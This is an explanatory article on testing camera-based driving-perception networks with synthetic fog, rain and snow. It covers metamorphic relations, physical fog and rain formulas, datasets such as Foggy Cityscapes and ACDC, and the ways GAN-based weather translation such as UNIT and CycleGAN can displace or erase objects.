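# Testing driving perception with synthetic fog, rain and snow: methods and limits

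## What is tested, and why testers alter existing images

Testers use synthetic weather to check the neural networks that interpret camera images in cars. They start with a road photograph for which the correct answer is already recorded, add fog, rain or snow by computer, run the network on the altered picture and check whether the output changes more than it should. This takes little effort because nobody has to wait for bad weather or label the new picture. The method assumes that the original answer is still correct after the weather is added, and it tests only the network's output on a picture, not what the car would then do.

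### Driver assistance and its camera networks

A driver-assistance system warns the driver or does some of the steering, braking or accelerating, while the driver remains responsible for the car. Examples from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, include an alert when the car approaches or crosses a lane marking, and automatic braking when a collision with a vehicle or pedestrian ahead is imminent. More advanced systems assist with steering and speed continuously. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which sets the approval rules for these systems, places them at level 2 on the 0-to-5 scale maintained by the engineering body SAE International. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) counts only levels 3 to 5 as true autonomous driving. The regulation accepts that a level 2 system may fail to recognise certain environmental conditions, and relies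 on the driver to compensate.

Inside such a system, a neural network turns camera images into information the rest of the software can use. Developers fit the network's numerical weights to a large set of example images rather than writing its rules themselves. *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Concas, Nurminen and colleagues, 2020) lists the outputs of this perception stage: the shape of the road, the vehicle's own position, road signals, and obstacles such as vehicles, pedestrians and animals.

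A perception network's output usually takes one of three forms. A steering network returns the steering angle as a single number. An object detector returns a rectangle around each car or pedestrian, with a class name. A segmentation network assigns a class, such as road, person or car, to every pixel. The form of output matters for testing because, as Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) explain in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, separate control software decides what to do with a segmentation result, whereas an end-to-end steering network issues the command itself. Much of the best-known work tests steering networks from a public competition run by the online school Udacity, so its evidence concerns research models rather than parts from cars on sale.

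The label is the recorded right answer, in the same form as the output. For a steering network, it is the angle a human driver applied when the camera took the frame, which the car can log automatically. But people have traditionally drawn boxes and pixel maps by hand.

### Why labelled bad weather is scarce

Large driving datasets consist mostly of images taken in clear daylight. Cityscapes, a widely used set of street scenes, contains no intense weather, according to *Structuring a Training Strategy to Robustify Perception Models with Realistic Image Augmentations* (2024). BDD100K is larger and more varied, but Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, counted only 23 foggy images among its 10,000 with pixel labels, and warned that the labels on its bad-weather images contain severe errors. To fill the gap in bad-weather data, they recorded the ACDC dataset. Brödermann, Bruggemann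 and colleagues (2024), in *MUSES*, later added another with more sensors.

| Dataset | Foggy images with pixel labels | Rainy | Snowy | Labelling time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 0 | 0 | 0 | over 1.5 hours |
| BDD100K | 23 | 213 | 765 | – |
| ACDC | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.3 hours |
| MUSES (day and night) | 583 | 584 | 583 | 4.6 hours |

The clear-weather time comes from *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) and includes quality control. Labelling a bad-weather image takes two to three times as long, largely because even people can't make out parts of the picture. The ACDC annotators first labelled only the pixels they were certain about, then filled in what they could using the surrounding video and a clear-weather photograph of the same place. This requires the recording team to drive every route twice. Brödermann and colleagues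 used the same procedure and also gave their annotators readings from a laser scanner and other sensors. Labelling 2,500 images took 11,827 hours.

Datasets labelled only with boxes are larger. According to *FogDrive* (2026), one of them, Seeing Through Fog, has about 100,000 annotations from some 10,000 km of driving in natural fog and snow. Steering labels don't have to be drawn, but someone still has to be driving when the bad weather occurs, and *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025) notes that real fog is rare. The Udacity test recording used in many of the experiments shows only sunny weather.

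Automatic labelling is starting to weaken one argument for altering existing images, that it saves the work of labelling new ones. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a large pretrained model guides the annotation of fog, rain and snow images. Such weather is still scarce, though, and the paper's dataset is deliberately small.

Altering existing images gets around both shortages. Foggy Cityscapes and RainCityscapes consist of clear Cityscapes images with fog or rain added. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) presents these datasets as a promising answer to scarce data. Adding fog to all 5,000 finely labelled images in Cityscapes would reuse labels that took more than 7,500 hours to produce.

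### The test oracle problem and metamorphic testing

A test oracle is the means of deciding whether a test's output is right or wrong. For a payroll program, the oracle can be a written specification. In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) argued that nobody can write such a specification by hand for a driving network, because it would have to recreate the logic of a human driver. A label can serve as the oracle for the photograph it belongs to, but a new photograph has no label. Software engineers call the difficulty of finding an oracle the test oracle problem.

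Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues introduced in 1998, lets testers check a program without knowing the correct output, by running it twice and comparing the results. Suppose a tester wants to check a program that computes the sine function but does not know the true value of sin(1.234). The tester does know that sin(x + 2π) = sin(x) for every x, so they run the program on 1.234 and again on 1.234 + 2π. If the results differ by more than rounding error, at least one of them is wrong.

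The known rule is a metamorphic relation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, state its general form, which in simpler notation is

p(f(x)) = g(p(x)) for every input x,

where p is the correct program, f is a change to the input and g is the matching change to the output. In the example above, f adds 2π and g leaves the output alone. *HOMRS* (2021) uses another property of the same function, sin(x + π) = −sin(x), in which g reverses the sign. Images allow both patterns. If f mirrors a picture of an empty road from left to right, g has to reverse the steering angle. If f adds rain, the usual choice is for g to do nothing: same road, about the same steering.

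*MarMot* (2023) cautions that a program can satisfy a metamorphic relation and still be wrong. A "sine" program that returns 0 for every input satisfies both sine relations. Similarly, a steering network that always steers straight ahead passes a fog test because its output is the same with and without fog.

The sine rules are theorems, so a program that breaks one has a bug. The weather rule is only an assumption about roads and drivers. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) states that testers assume the change of weather keeps the meaning of the scene. When a network breaks the weather rule, the fault may lie in the network or in the rule.

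### Label-preserving transformations in training and in testing

A label-preserving transformation is a change to an image that its user assumes will leave the label correct. Whether it does depends on the task. If a picture is shifted slightly to the left, the label "there is a car in it" stays correct, but the car's box and every entry in the pixel map move. Moderate fog doesn't move anything in the image, so it seems safe for all three kinds of output.

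Developers used these transformations for training long before testers adopted them. In this practice, called data augmentation, developers flip, crop, brighten or fog each training image and keep its label, which gives the network more examples to learn from. *Structuring a Training Strategy to Robustify Perception Models with Realistic Image Augmentations* is a recent example, aimed at segmentation networks that must work in bad weather.

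In testing, the weights stay fixed, and the network's output on the altered image is checked against the inherited label. In training, one wrongly labelled example among many thousands shifts the weights very slightly, but in testing it produces a false alarm that somebody has to investigate, or hides a real error. Test images can also be used for training afterwards, as when Tian and colleagues retrained their networks on their synthetic images to make them more robust. Once a developer has done this, the same images can no longer be used to measure how the network handles fog it was not trained on.

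### One image from start to finish

Suppose the seed image, the original clear-weather photograph, shows a gentle left-hand bend. The human driver was steering 6° left when the camera took it, so the label is 6° left. The tester runs the network on the seed image and gets 7° left, which is close enough to the label.

The tester then adds fog to the image, for example with a ready-made filter from photo-editing software or a formula that fades each pixel according to its distance from the camera. The foggy image keeps the label of 6° left, but when the tester runs the network again, it returns 5° right.

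Zhang and colleagues compare the network's output on the foggy image with its output on the seed image, which here gives a difference of 12°. Tian and colleagues compare the foggy output with the human label, which gives 11°. More than one steering angle is safe on a real road, so the tester allows a tolerance. With a tolerance of 10°, the smallest that Zhang and colleagues used, the foggy image fails under either comparison. This failure is an inconsistency, which means a breach of the metamorphic relation by more than the tolerance. If the network had returned 1° left for the foggy image, the differences would have been 6° and 5°, and the image would have passed. The tester repeats the procedure over thousands of seed images and counts the failures.

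Testers follow the same steps for an object detector, but they check whether it still draws a box around the labeled pedestrian. For a segmentation network, they measure how much of its pixel map still matches the label.

This inconsistency has several possible explanations. The network may be fragile. The fog may not look like anything a camera would record on a real road. Or the fog may be so thick that a sensible driver would also have acted differently, in which case 6° left is no longer the right answer.

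### Single-image testing, closed-loop testing and safety violations

That example is single-image testing, which scores a network's outputs on fixed images that those outputs cannot influence. The network's output of 5° right was scored but did not steer a car, and the next frame still came from the recording of the human's drive. This method is also called offline, open-loop or model-level testing. The term "single-image testing" also covers networks that take in a sequence of frames, as long as the sequence is fixed in advance. The Udacity model Chauffeur, for example, uses the previous 100 frames.

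In closed-loop testing, also known as online or system-level testing, the system drives. Ul Haq and colleagues did this by connecting steering networks to a driving simulator. The simulator produces a camera image, the network returns a steering angle, the simulator moves the car for one short time step, and the next image shows the road from the car's new position. An early mistake therefore changes everything that comes after it. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that an open-loop test scores the system in situations that an expert driver got into, while a closed-loop test scores it in situations that it gets itself into. Practitioners in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) used open-loop tests mainly for individual components, and complained that without feedback they could hardly measure how a perception error affects the rest of the system.

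Closed-loop testing can reveal safety violations, in which the moving vehicle breaches a safety requirement, for example by colliding with something or leaving its lane. Ul Haq and colleagues recorded a violation whenever the car strayed 1.5 metres or more from the centre of its lane.

An inconsistency is measured in degrees of steering angle on an image and a safety violation in metres on the road, and neither implies the other. The Udacity camera took 20 frames a second, so a single badly wrong steering angle lasts a twentieth of a second, and the next output may correct it. A steady error of 2° to the right would pass a test with a 10° threshold on every frame but could still carry a car out of its lane. Researchers have therefore had to measure how often inconsistencies and safety violations occur together.

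### Origins

The approach took shape in 2017 and 2018. An earlier tool, DeepXplore, searched for images on which several networks disagreed, so it could not test one network alone. Tian and colleagues removed that restriction by using metamorphic relations, and they simulated fog and rain with image filters. Zhang and colleagues found those effects unrealistic and trained a generative network on clear and bad-weather footage to produce heavy snow and rain. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) described the two projects as one line of work. Newer generators include diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise step by step and can now produce video as well as stills. Synthetic datasets such as *FogDrive* now cover several types of sensor, with fog in graded strengths.

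## Fog, rain and snow added by filters and physical formulas

The simplest way to add weather to a photograph is a filter that treats every part of the picture the same way. Tian and colleagues made their fog and rain by stacking several Adobe Photoshop filters. They class both effects as convolutions, which replace each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it and use no information about distance. They list the settings for the other seven changes in their study, such as rotations from 3° to 30°, but none for fog or rain. Their tool found thousands of wrong steering outputs, but the visibility that the foggy images correspond to is unknown.

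Later benchmarks graded the strength of each effect. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, defined 15 ways of corrupting a photograph, including fog, snow and frost, at five levels each. They intended these corruptions for testing and discouraged training on them. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the same set to Cityscapes street scenes. The average precision of Faster R-CNN, a common object detector, fell from 36.4 to 12.2. (Average precision is a score out of 100 that rewards finding every object and penalises false or badly placed boxes.) The lower score is an average over all 15 corruptions, most of which are noise, blur and digital faults, so it doesn't measure the effect of bad weather alone, though people sometimes read it that way.

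The code for the benchmark's fog is public, and the software library YAMLE includes an adapted copy. The program first draws a random cloud pattern by setting the midpoints of a coarse grid to the average of their neighbours plus a random amount, then repeating this on finer and finer grids with smaller random amounts. It then adds the cloud to the photograph and scales the sum back to the normal brightness range. For a typical photograph, this scaling leaves both a pedestrian 5 m away and a lorry 200 m away with about 40% of their contrast at the mildest level and 25% at the strongest.

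### The fog law

In real fog, light from a distant object passes through more droplets than light from a near one, so near objects stay fairly clear while distant ones vanish. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, argue that filters which ignore distance produce images unlikely to occur in the real world. The standard formula for daytime fog, Koschmieder's law, works out the effect pixel by pixel:

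I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

Here J is the pixel's brightness in the clear photograph and I is its brightness in the foggy one. The distance from the camera to the object in the pixel is d. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. A is the airlight, the brightness of the fog itself, which makes up more of the pixel's brightness as the object's own light fades. The attenuation coefficient β sets how thick the fog is.

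Visibility is the distance d at which t has dropped to 0.05, leaving 5% of an object's contrast. Solving exp(−βd) = 0.05 gives d = 2.996/β, or about 3/β. Meteorologists call it fog only when visibility is below 1 km, which corresponds to a β of at least 0.003 per metre.

This example uses a fog with β = 0.03 per metre, which gives a visibility of about 100 m, and an airlight of 200 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. In the clear photograph, a dark car has a pixel value of 40 and the road beside it has a value of 80. The table shows the two pixel values in fog at different distances, and how a flat filter that keeps 40% of the contrast would change the difference between them.

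| Distance | t | Car pixel | Road pixel | Difference in fog | Difference with flat filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph | 1 | 40 | 80 | 40 | – |
| 10 m | 0.74 | 81 | 111 | 30 | 16 |
| 50 m | 0.22 | 164 | 173 | 9 | 16 |
| 100 m | 0.05 | 192 | 194 | 2 | 16 |

Both pixels receive the same airlight, so it cancels and their difference is 40·t. The flat filter matches the law only at about 30 m. At shorter distances it removes too much contrast, so a network may fail the test by missing a pedestrian whom real fog would barely obscure. At longer distances it removes too little, so a network may pass by detecting a car that real fog would hide.

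The law also assumes, by using a single β, that the fog is equally thick everywhere, without banks or patches. It uses a single A as well, which gives the whole scene the same airlight. This is generally true only by day, because at night the light comes from lamps and headlights, and the glow of the fog varies from place to place.

### Foggy Cityscapes and the need for depth

Applying the law requires the distance d at every pixel, which a photograph does not contain. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2017) could add fog to Cityscapes because its cameras recorded in stereo. A matching program calculates distance from how far each point shifts between the left and right pictures. The resulting depth map has large holes and severe errors, so most of the work in making Foggy Cityscapes went into repairing it.

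Their program first discards the depth of any pixel whose colour does not agree between the two pictures. It then divides the photograph into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour and treats each as a flat surface. The program fits a plane to the depth readings in each patch that has enough valid ones, and gives any other patch the plane of a nearby patch of similar colour. It then calculates t for every pixel and smooths it without blurring across the outlines in the photograph.

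Errors in the depth map cause the filter to add the wrong amount of fog. With the fog settings in the table, the pixel value of a car 20 m away should rise from 40 to 112. If the depth map places the car at 50 m, the value rises to 164, and the car nearly disappears at a distance where a real driver would still see it. If the depth map places the car too close, the car gets too little fog and leaves a clear patch in the image.

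Sakaridis and colleagues tested how cruder depth repairs affect training. They retrained a segmentation network on 498 of their foggy images and tested it on 101 real foggy photographs, scoring the overlap between predicted and labelled regions, averaged over the classes. The score rose from 34.9% to 37.8% with the full repair, but only to 36.2% when they filled each hole with the nearest valid depth and skipped the smoothing, so more than half of the gain depended on the quality of the depth map. The gain also depended on the training schedule. Under a different schedule, even the best fog lowered the score slightly, to 34.4%. Bad depth may distort a test result by more or less than it affected training here.

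Even with good depth data, many Cityscapes images do not produce convincing fog. Most of the scenes have a clear sky, and the formula leaves their hard shadows and strong contrast in place, so the result does not look like fog. In other images, the program estimated the airlight from something other than sky. Sakaridis and colleagues removed both kinds and kept 550 of the 3,475 finely labelled training and validation images. Testers who require convincing fog can therefore reuse the existing labels for only about one in six of these images.

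Each scene was rendered in fog at five visibilities, from about 600 m down to 50 m. Michaelis and colleagues ran their detector on the three lightest versions. Its average precision fell from 36.4 in clear weather to 30.2 at 600 m, 25.1 at 300 m and 18.7 at 150 m. They then trained the same detector on a mixture of ordinary images and copies repainted with the textures of random paintings, to reduce its reliance on texture. With no fog in its training images, the retrained detector scored 26.2 at 150 m, so much of what the first detector missed was still detectable in the foggy images.

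Other projects get depth from other sources. *Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2018) describes a fog simulation for Cityscapes that also uses the hand-drawn class labels to guide its filter. This should keep the fog from spilling across the edges of objects, but fog that follows the labelled outlines might also make images easier to segment than real fog would. Kar and colleagues use a neural network that estimates depth from a single photograph, so their method can be applied to almost any dataset. In *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data*, Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019) added fog to 25,000 computer-generated street scenes, in which the distance to every surface is known.

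### What graded fog makes possible

*FogDrive* applies the camera-fog program of Hahner and colleagues to scenes from the driving simulator CARLA. The dataset contains 666 scenes of 20 seconds, each in one clear and three foggy versions. The vehicles are in the same places in every version, so any change in a network's score between versions is due to the fog. The table gives results for one detector design, scored by mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 1.

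| Visibility | β per metre | Trained on clear images | Trained on fog of the same density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0 | 0.692 | – |
| about 165 m | 0.018 | 0.561 | 0.693 |
| 100 m | 0.030 | 0.459 | 0.716 |
| 50 m | 0.060 | 0.272 | 0.647 |

A tester can see how quickly a detector deteriorates as fog thickens, which a single set of foggy images cannot show. In the thickest fog, the detector trained on clear images got worse mainly by missing more vehicles. The share of vehicles it found fell from 62% to 25%, while the share of its boxes that were correct fell only from 81% to 69%.

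The last column shows that a detector trained for fog could still find most of the vehicles, so the fog had not erased them. At 100 m visibility, that detector even beat the clear-weather result. *FogDrive* attributes this to the labels stopping at 100 m, which means this fog hides distracting background without hiding any labelled vehicle. In the 50 m fog, the labels still extend to 100 m, so the detector is expected to find some vehicles that no camera could pick out.

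The dataset is a limited substitute for real roads. It has no pedestrians or cyclists, and half its scenes take place at night, when the law's assumption of constant airlight is least realistic.

Visibility in metres is a better measure of severity than how much the image has changed. Fog alters nearly every pixel but leaves outlines intact, whereas random bright and dark dots alter few pixels but can severely impair a detector. Michaelis and colleagues found no simple relationship between the size of the pixel change and the loss of performance. A standard index of image similarity predicted the loss little better, with a correlation of 0.48. Kar and colleagues used that index to set the five levels of their distance-dependent fog, so that each level would match the corresponding flat fog on average. Their levels allow a comparison of the two methods but do not correspond to fixed visibilities.

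### Rendering rain

In a photograph, distant raindrops are too small to see one by one and together act like thin fog, while near drops leave streaks. In *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020) built a program that adds both effects to an existing photograph at a chosen rainfall rate. The program also needs a depth map, the camera's optical data and the car's speed.

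The program first fades the distant parts of the scene with an exponential like the one in the fog law, but with β proportional to the rainfall rate R to the power 0.67. Doubling the rate therefore multiplies β by about 1.6. If the formula takes distance in kilometres, as the size of its constant implies, rain of 100 mm an hour gives a visibility of roughly 440 m, so even a downpour obscures the scene less than moderate fog does.

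A particle simulator next calculates where each drop wider than 1 mm is when the shutter opens and when it closes. The car's motion slants the drops' paths. At 50 mm of rain an hour, only about 1.2% of these drops are close and large enough to cover a whole pixel, for a stationary camera like the one used to record the KITTI driving dataset. The program draws these as streaks. For each one, it takes the best-fitting of 20 streak images from an existing database, picks one of ten variants that reproduce the wobble of a falling drop, and stretches it along the simulated path.

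The brightness of a streak depends on the surroundings, because a drop acts like a very wide lens, gathering light from a field of 165°, while an ordinary camera covers 70° to 100°. The program therefore extends the photograph into a rough panorama and gives each streak 94% of the average light in the drop's field of view plus 6% of the average over the whole panorama. It then blurs streaks that are out of focus, blends them into the picture according to the exposure time, and restores the original average brightness, as a camera's automatic exposure would. For rain falling at 100 mm an hour, this takes about two minutes per image on one processor core. The program does not check whether objects hide the streaks, so a drop that should be behind a parked van can appear in front of it.

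This procedure does not make the road look wet. In a second version, Tremblay and colleagues first passed the photograph through CycleGAN, a trained image generator, which gave it the gloom and wet surfaces of rainy footage from the nuScenes driving dataset. They then drew the fog-like veil and the streaks on top.

They tested the purely physical version on six object detectors, using KITTI images, and on six segmentation networks, using Cityscapes images. In rain of 200 mm an hour, every detector lost at least 12% of its clear-weather score, and three lost 25% to 30%. Segmentation scores fell much more, by almost 60% in strong rain. ESPNet was among the three best segmentation networks in clear weather but came last in the heaviest rain, where it lost 85% of its score. Clear-weather results were therefore a poor guide for choosing a network for rain. However, the top rate of 200 mm an hour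 is extreme, and would leave 20 cm of water on level ground after an hour.

Sixty-seven people rated how realistic the rain looked in 42 images. On a scale from 0 to 1, real photographs of rain averaged 0.77. Images from CycleGAN alone averaged 0.68, those from CycleGAN combined with physical rendering 0.52, and those from physical rendering alone 0.44, while three earlier methods scored between 0.08 and 0.30. CycleGAN alone thus scored highest among the synthetic methods, although it used the least physics and sometimes painted the reflection of a pole where no pole stood. It also gives testers no control over how hard the rain falls, which they need for a graded test.

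For comparison, in real rain from the nuScenes dataset, the detector YOLOv2's score fell from 32.5% on clear images to 16.3% on rainy ones. Another table in the same paper lists 24.7% and 11.1%, also a fall of about half. A segmentation network's score fell from 40.8% to 18.7%, but that test used only 25 clear and 25 rainy images, labelled by hand.

Tremblay and colleagues then retrained the networks on 1,000 images with synthetic rain, starting with light rain and working up to 100 mm an hour. On real rain, the detector improved from 16.3% to 19.7% with either the physical or the combined version, and segmentation improved from 18.7% to 25.6% with the physical version. The researchers call the gains "quite modest".

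The detector did far better on synthetic rain. At 200 mm an hour, heavier than any rain in its training, it scored 31.0% after retraining with the physical version, up from 20.4% before. The original detector scored 34.6% in clear weather. Retraining therefore recovered about three-quarters of the loss in synthetic rain, but only about a fifth of the loss in real rain. One likely reason is that the rainy nuScenes frames show no visible falling rain. They show dark skies and out-of-focus drops on the lens, neither of which the physical program produces. *FogDrive*'s good results after training on fog call for the same caution, because the same formula produced both the training fog and the test fog.

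### Falling snow and lying snow

Formulas simulate falling snow, which obstructs the view, much better than snow on the ground, which changes the scene itself.

The common-corruption benchmark adds snow without using depth, as it does with fog. According to the code in YAMLE, the program generates random dots, enlarges them, deletes the faint ones and smears the rest roughly vertically. It also whitens the photograph a little and adds the flakes twice, the second time upside down. The flakes don't grow larger towards the camera, disappear behind objects or settle. Even so, Michaelis and colleagues show images with this snow in which detectors miss objects that a person sees easily.

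*Simulating Photo-realistic Snow and Fog on Existing Images*, by von Bernuth, Volk and Bringmann, places falling snow in the scene's three dimensions. According to *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026), the method reconstructs the scene in 3D and uses graphics software to render the weather into it, with physically motivated settings. A parked car can therefore hide the flakes behind it, and the thickness of the fog depends on distance.

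Adding lying snow would require information about which surfaces face the sky, which are sheltered, where tyres have cleared tracks and where a plough has left a bank. The program would then have to replace the colour and texture of the covered surfaces, which no formula applied to pixels one at a time can do. Ruck and colleagues list plausible snow accumulation among the effects that rule-based image libraries cannot capture. The difference between falling and lying snow matters most for steering, because lying snow covers the lane markings that falling flakes leave in place. Passing a test with added flakes shows that a steering network tolerates clutter in the air, but not that it can follow a snow-covered road.

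### What the formulas leave out

Wet roads are the best-documented omission from these methods. Water darkens the road and makes it reflect cars, lamps and sky, so the camera image shows shapes on the road that are not objects. People asked by Tremblay and colleagues what made an image of real rain convincing mainly named wetness and falling rain. CycleGAN images with wet roads but no visible rain streaks reduced YOLOv2's score about as much as physically rendered rain of 100 mm an hour on a dry road. Wetness may not account for the whole effect, because CycleGAN also blurred the entire image.

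Neither the fog law nor the rain program includes drops on the lens or windscreen. These drops can smear or cover part of the view for many frames, whereas a falling drop is gone by the next frame. Both also leave out headlight glare. The fog law uses a single airlight for the whole scene, so an oncoming car's lamps fade with distance like any other bright object and produce no halo.

Adding weather to a photograph also leaves the traffic as it was on the clear day. In real fog, drivers slow down, leave larger gaps and switch on their lights, and some people stay at home. Real recordings therefore don't allow the effects of fog to be separated from those of lighting and traffic, which *FogDrive* gives as a reason for using a simulator. Altered photographs do separate them, but as a result they show fog, rain or snow only with clear-day traffic.

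## Weather produced by trained image generators

Snow on the ground and wet roads are hard to describe with formulas, but an image generator can learn how they look from the many photographs that show them, then repaint a clear picture to match. This method, called image translation, needs no depth map or physics, and it can whiten a verge or make tarmac shine. However, the generator redraws the whole picture and can shift, erase or invent things, so the tester cannot rely on every outline staying in place, as it does when the fog law fades each pixel.

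### Generative adversarial networks

The earlier weather translators are generative adversarial networks (GANs). Song and colleagues describe a GAN as two neural networks that learn at the same time. The generator produces images, and the discriminator receives a mix of these and real photographs and estimates which are real. Training makes the discriminator better at telling the two apart and the generator better at producing images that the discriminator classifies as real, until the generated images closely resemble the photographs.

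For weather, the generator starts from a clear photograph, and the discriminator compares the result with real photographs of snow. Training doesn't require matching pairs that show the same street with the same cars in sun and in snow, which would be nearly impossible to collect. Without pairs, the discriminator can only check that the output looks like a snowy road, so a generator that turned every clear photograph into a convincing picture of some other snowy road would pass. Liu, Breuel and Kautz (2017), in *Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation Networks*, point out that two separate collections of images can be matched up in infinitely many ways, so the designer has to add an assumption.

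### UNIT, the model behind DeepRoad

Zhang and colleagues made the test images for DeepRoad with UNIT, a model developed by Liu and colleagues. UNIT is based on the assumption that a clear picture and a snowy picture of the same scene can both be reduced to the same set of numbers, called the latent code. In Liu and colleagues' illustration, the code stands for something like "car in front, trees in back", and the weather determines only how green the trees look.

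UNIT has six parts. With clear weather as 1 and snow as 2, the encoders E1 and E2 turn a picture of each kind into a code. The generators G1 and G2 turn a code back into a picture of each kind, and the discriminators D1 and D2 check whether such pictures look real. To translate a clear picture x, the program encodes it as clear and decodes it as snowy:

snowy picture = G2(E1(x))

Training minimises three penalties, or losses:

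- The reconstruction loss compares G1(E1(x)) with x, pixel by pixel, and does the same for snowy pictures. It forces the code to retain enough of the scene to redraw it. A further term keeps the codes from both encoders close to the same bell-shaped distribution.
- The adversarial loss penalises G2(E1(x)) when D2 can tell it from real snow, and likewise in the other direction.
- The cycle-consistency loss sends a picture to snow and back, and compares G1(E2(G2(E1(x)))) with the original x.

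Liu and colleagues also made the two encoders share their last layers and the two generators share their first layers. They acknowledged that sharing layers does not by itself give matching scenes the same code, and relied on adversarial training for that. There is no real snowy photograph of the same scene, so none of the losses compares the snowy output with one.

Zhang and colleagues sampled clear-weather frames from two sunny Udacity highway recordings of 15,212 and 5,614 frames. They also used 1,000 frames of heavy snow and 1,000 of hard rain, each set from a single YouTube video. The snow video's title describes a drive in Greenville, North Carolina, at 7 a.m. on 4 January 2018, and the rain video's title describes an hour of rain on a car roof as a relaxing sound. The researchers skipped nearly identical frames, removed by hand those in which wipers crossed the windscreen, and shrank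 the rest to 240 by 320 pixels.

Because the snow images come from a single video, UNIT cannot separate snow from the other differences between that video and the Udacity footage, such as the camera, windscreen, roadside and time of day. The discriminator rewards the generator for reproducing any of these differences. Zhang and colleagues praised one generated snow scene with a dark sky and light in front of the car, but those features may owe more to the early hour than to the snow. If a steering network makes an error on such an image, snow is only one possible cause. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) adds that UNIT depends on the two kinds of image having similar patterns, a condition that footage of a Californian highway and a relaxation video may not meet.

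Zhang and colleagues judged the realism of the pictures by eye and did not measure whether cars and lane edges had stayed in place. Their tool has no severity setting, so lighter snow would require a different video and a newly trained model.

UNIT also translates each frame separately, so a patch of snow can change from one frame to the next. This flicker could affect networks that use several frames. Autumn, the steering network with the most inconsistencies in the researchers' tests, starts by calculating how the picture has moved between frames, which flicker would disrupt. The researchers suggested instead that Autumn was inconsistent because it has no memory of earlier frames.

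### CycleGAN

CycleGAN, from *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017), does not use the shared code. One generator turns clear pictures into snowy ones, another turns snowy pictures into clear ones, and applying both in turn must return the original. CycleGAN produces only one snowy version of each seed image, so a tester can't vary the amount of snow. The paper reports that CycleGAN often succeeds with changes of colour and texture but had "little success" with changes of shape. For example, it barely altered dogs when trained to turn them into cats. A snowbank changes a scene's shape as well as its colour, so CycleGAN should be better at whitening a verge than at piling snow on it.

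Teeti, Muşat and colleagues (2022), in *Vision in adverse weather*, used CycleGAN for an autonomous racing car that has to detect traffic cones. They trained one translator on a YouTube video of London streets at night and another on their own pictures taken through a wet lens, an effect that the fog and rain formulas omit. They used these to turn sunny pictures into 911 night pictures and 800 droplet pictures, and reused the sunny labels. They measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a neural network's encodings of generated and real pictures. A lower FID is better, and they got 84 for night and 138 for droplets.

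Detectors trained with these pictures did better on real night and droplet images. For four of the five detectors, the average gain was 42.7 percentage points at night and 4.4 with droplets. A single video from another city was therefore enough to improve detection at night, but picture quality matters more for testing than for training.

Some poorly generated images are missing people who were in the original. *CycleGAN with three different unpaired datasets* (2022) shows a summer-to-winter translation that erased a woman standing in front of a tree, and another season change that covered a large statue with grass. The cycle loss discourages such erasures because the reverse translation would have to redraw the woman from nothing, but the effect is weak for small objects because the loss is averaged over all pixels. At DeepRoad's resolution, a pedestrian 12 pixels wide and 32 tall fills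 0.5% of the picture, so erasing one raises the loss very little. In a test of pedestrian detection, the label would then mark a pedestrian who is no longer in the image.

GANs built specifically for rain also have trouble with placement. In *Rain Beyond Streaks*, Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues (2026) found that the recent GAN TPSeNCE sometimes put puddles outside the road or drew them in the wrong perspective, and offered little control over how hard it rained. To give it a fair chance in a survey of viewers, they generated several pictures and discarded the faulty ones, which a tester with thousands of images can hardly do by hand.

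### Why a round trip does not keep objects in place

Cycle consistency does not guarantee that a translated image preserves the scene, even though it requires the original picture to be recoverable. Zhang, Yang and Zheng (2018) explain why in *Translating and Segmenting Multimodal Medical Volumes*, and their argument about medical scans also applies to road images.

Let S be a translator from clear to snow and C the translator back, with C(S(x)) = x. Let T be a change that mirrors a picture from left to right, so that applying it twice restores the picture. Now replace the translators with two faulty ones:

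S′(x) = T(S(x)) and C′(y) = C(T(y))

S′ adds snow and mirrors the road. C′ mirrors it again before removing the snow. Applying both gives C′(S′(x)) = C(T(T(S(x)))) = C(S(x)) = x, so the cycle loss is zero. The discriminator is unlikely to reject the mirrored image, because it shows a realistic snowy road and real roads bend both ways. But a left-hand bend labelled 6° left is now a right-hand bend, so a steering network that correctly outputs 6° right will fail the test. The same argument applies to any shift, rotation or stretch that C′ can undo. UNIT's other two losses don't rule out mirroring either, since its snow encoder and snow generator could both mirror the image.

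Mirroring is unlikely, because these networks mostly repaint each part of a picture using the pixels around it. A lane edge that moves by a few pixels is more plausible, and the cycle loss allows that too. In the medical scans, CycleGAN lost entire structures, including the spine. Zhang, Yang and Zheng responded by adding a segmentation network that checked whether each translated scan still matched its label. Their score for correct shapes rose modestly, from 66.8% to 69.2% on one type of scan and from 67.5% to 69.6% on the other. *Geometry-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks for One-Sided Unsupervised Domain Mapping* (2018) instead requires that a rotated or otherwise geometrically transformed picture yield a translation transformed in the same way. This also reduces such distortions but does not rule them out.

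### MUNIT and adjustable weather

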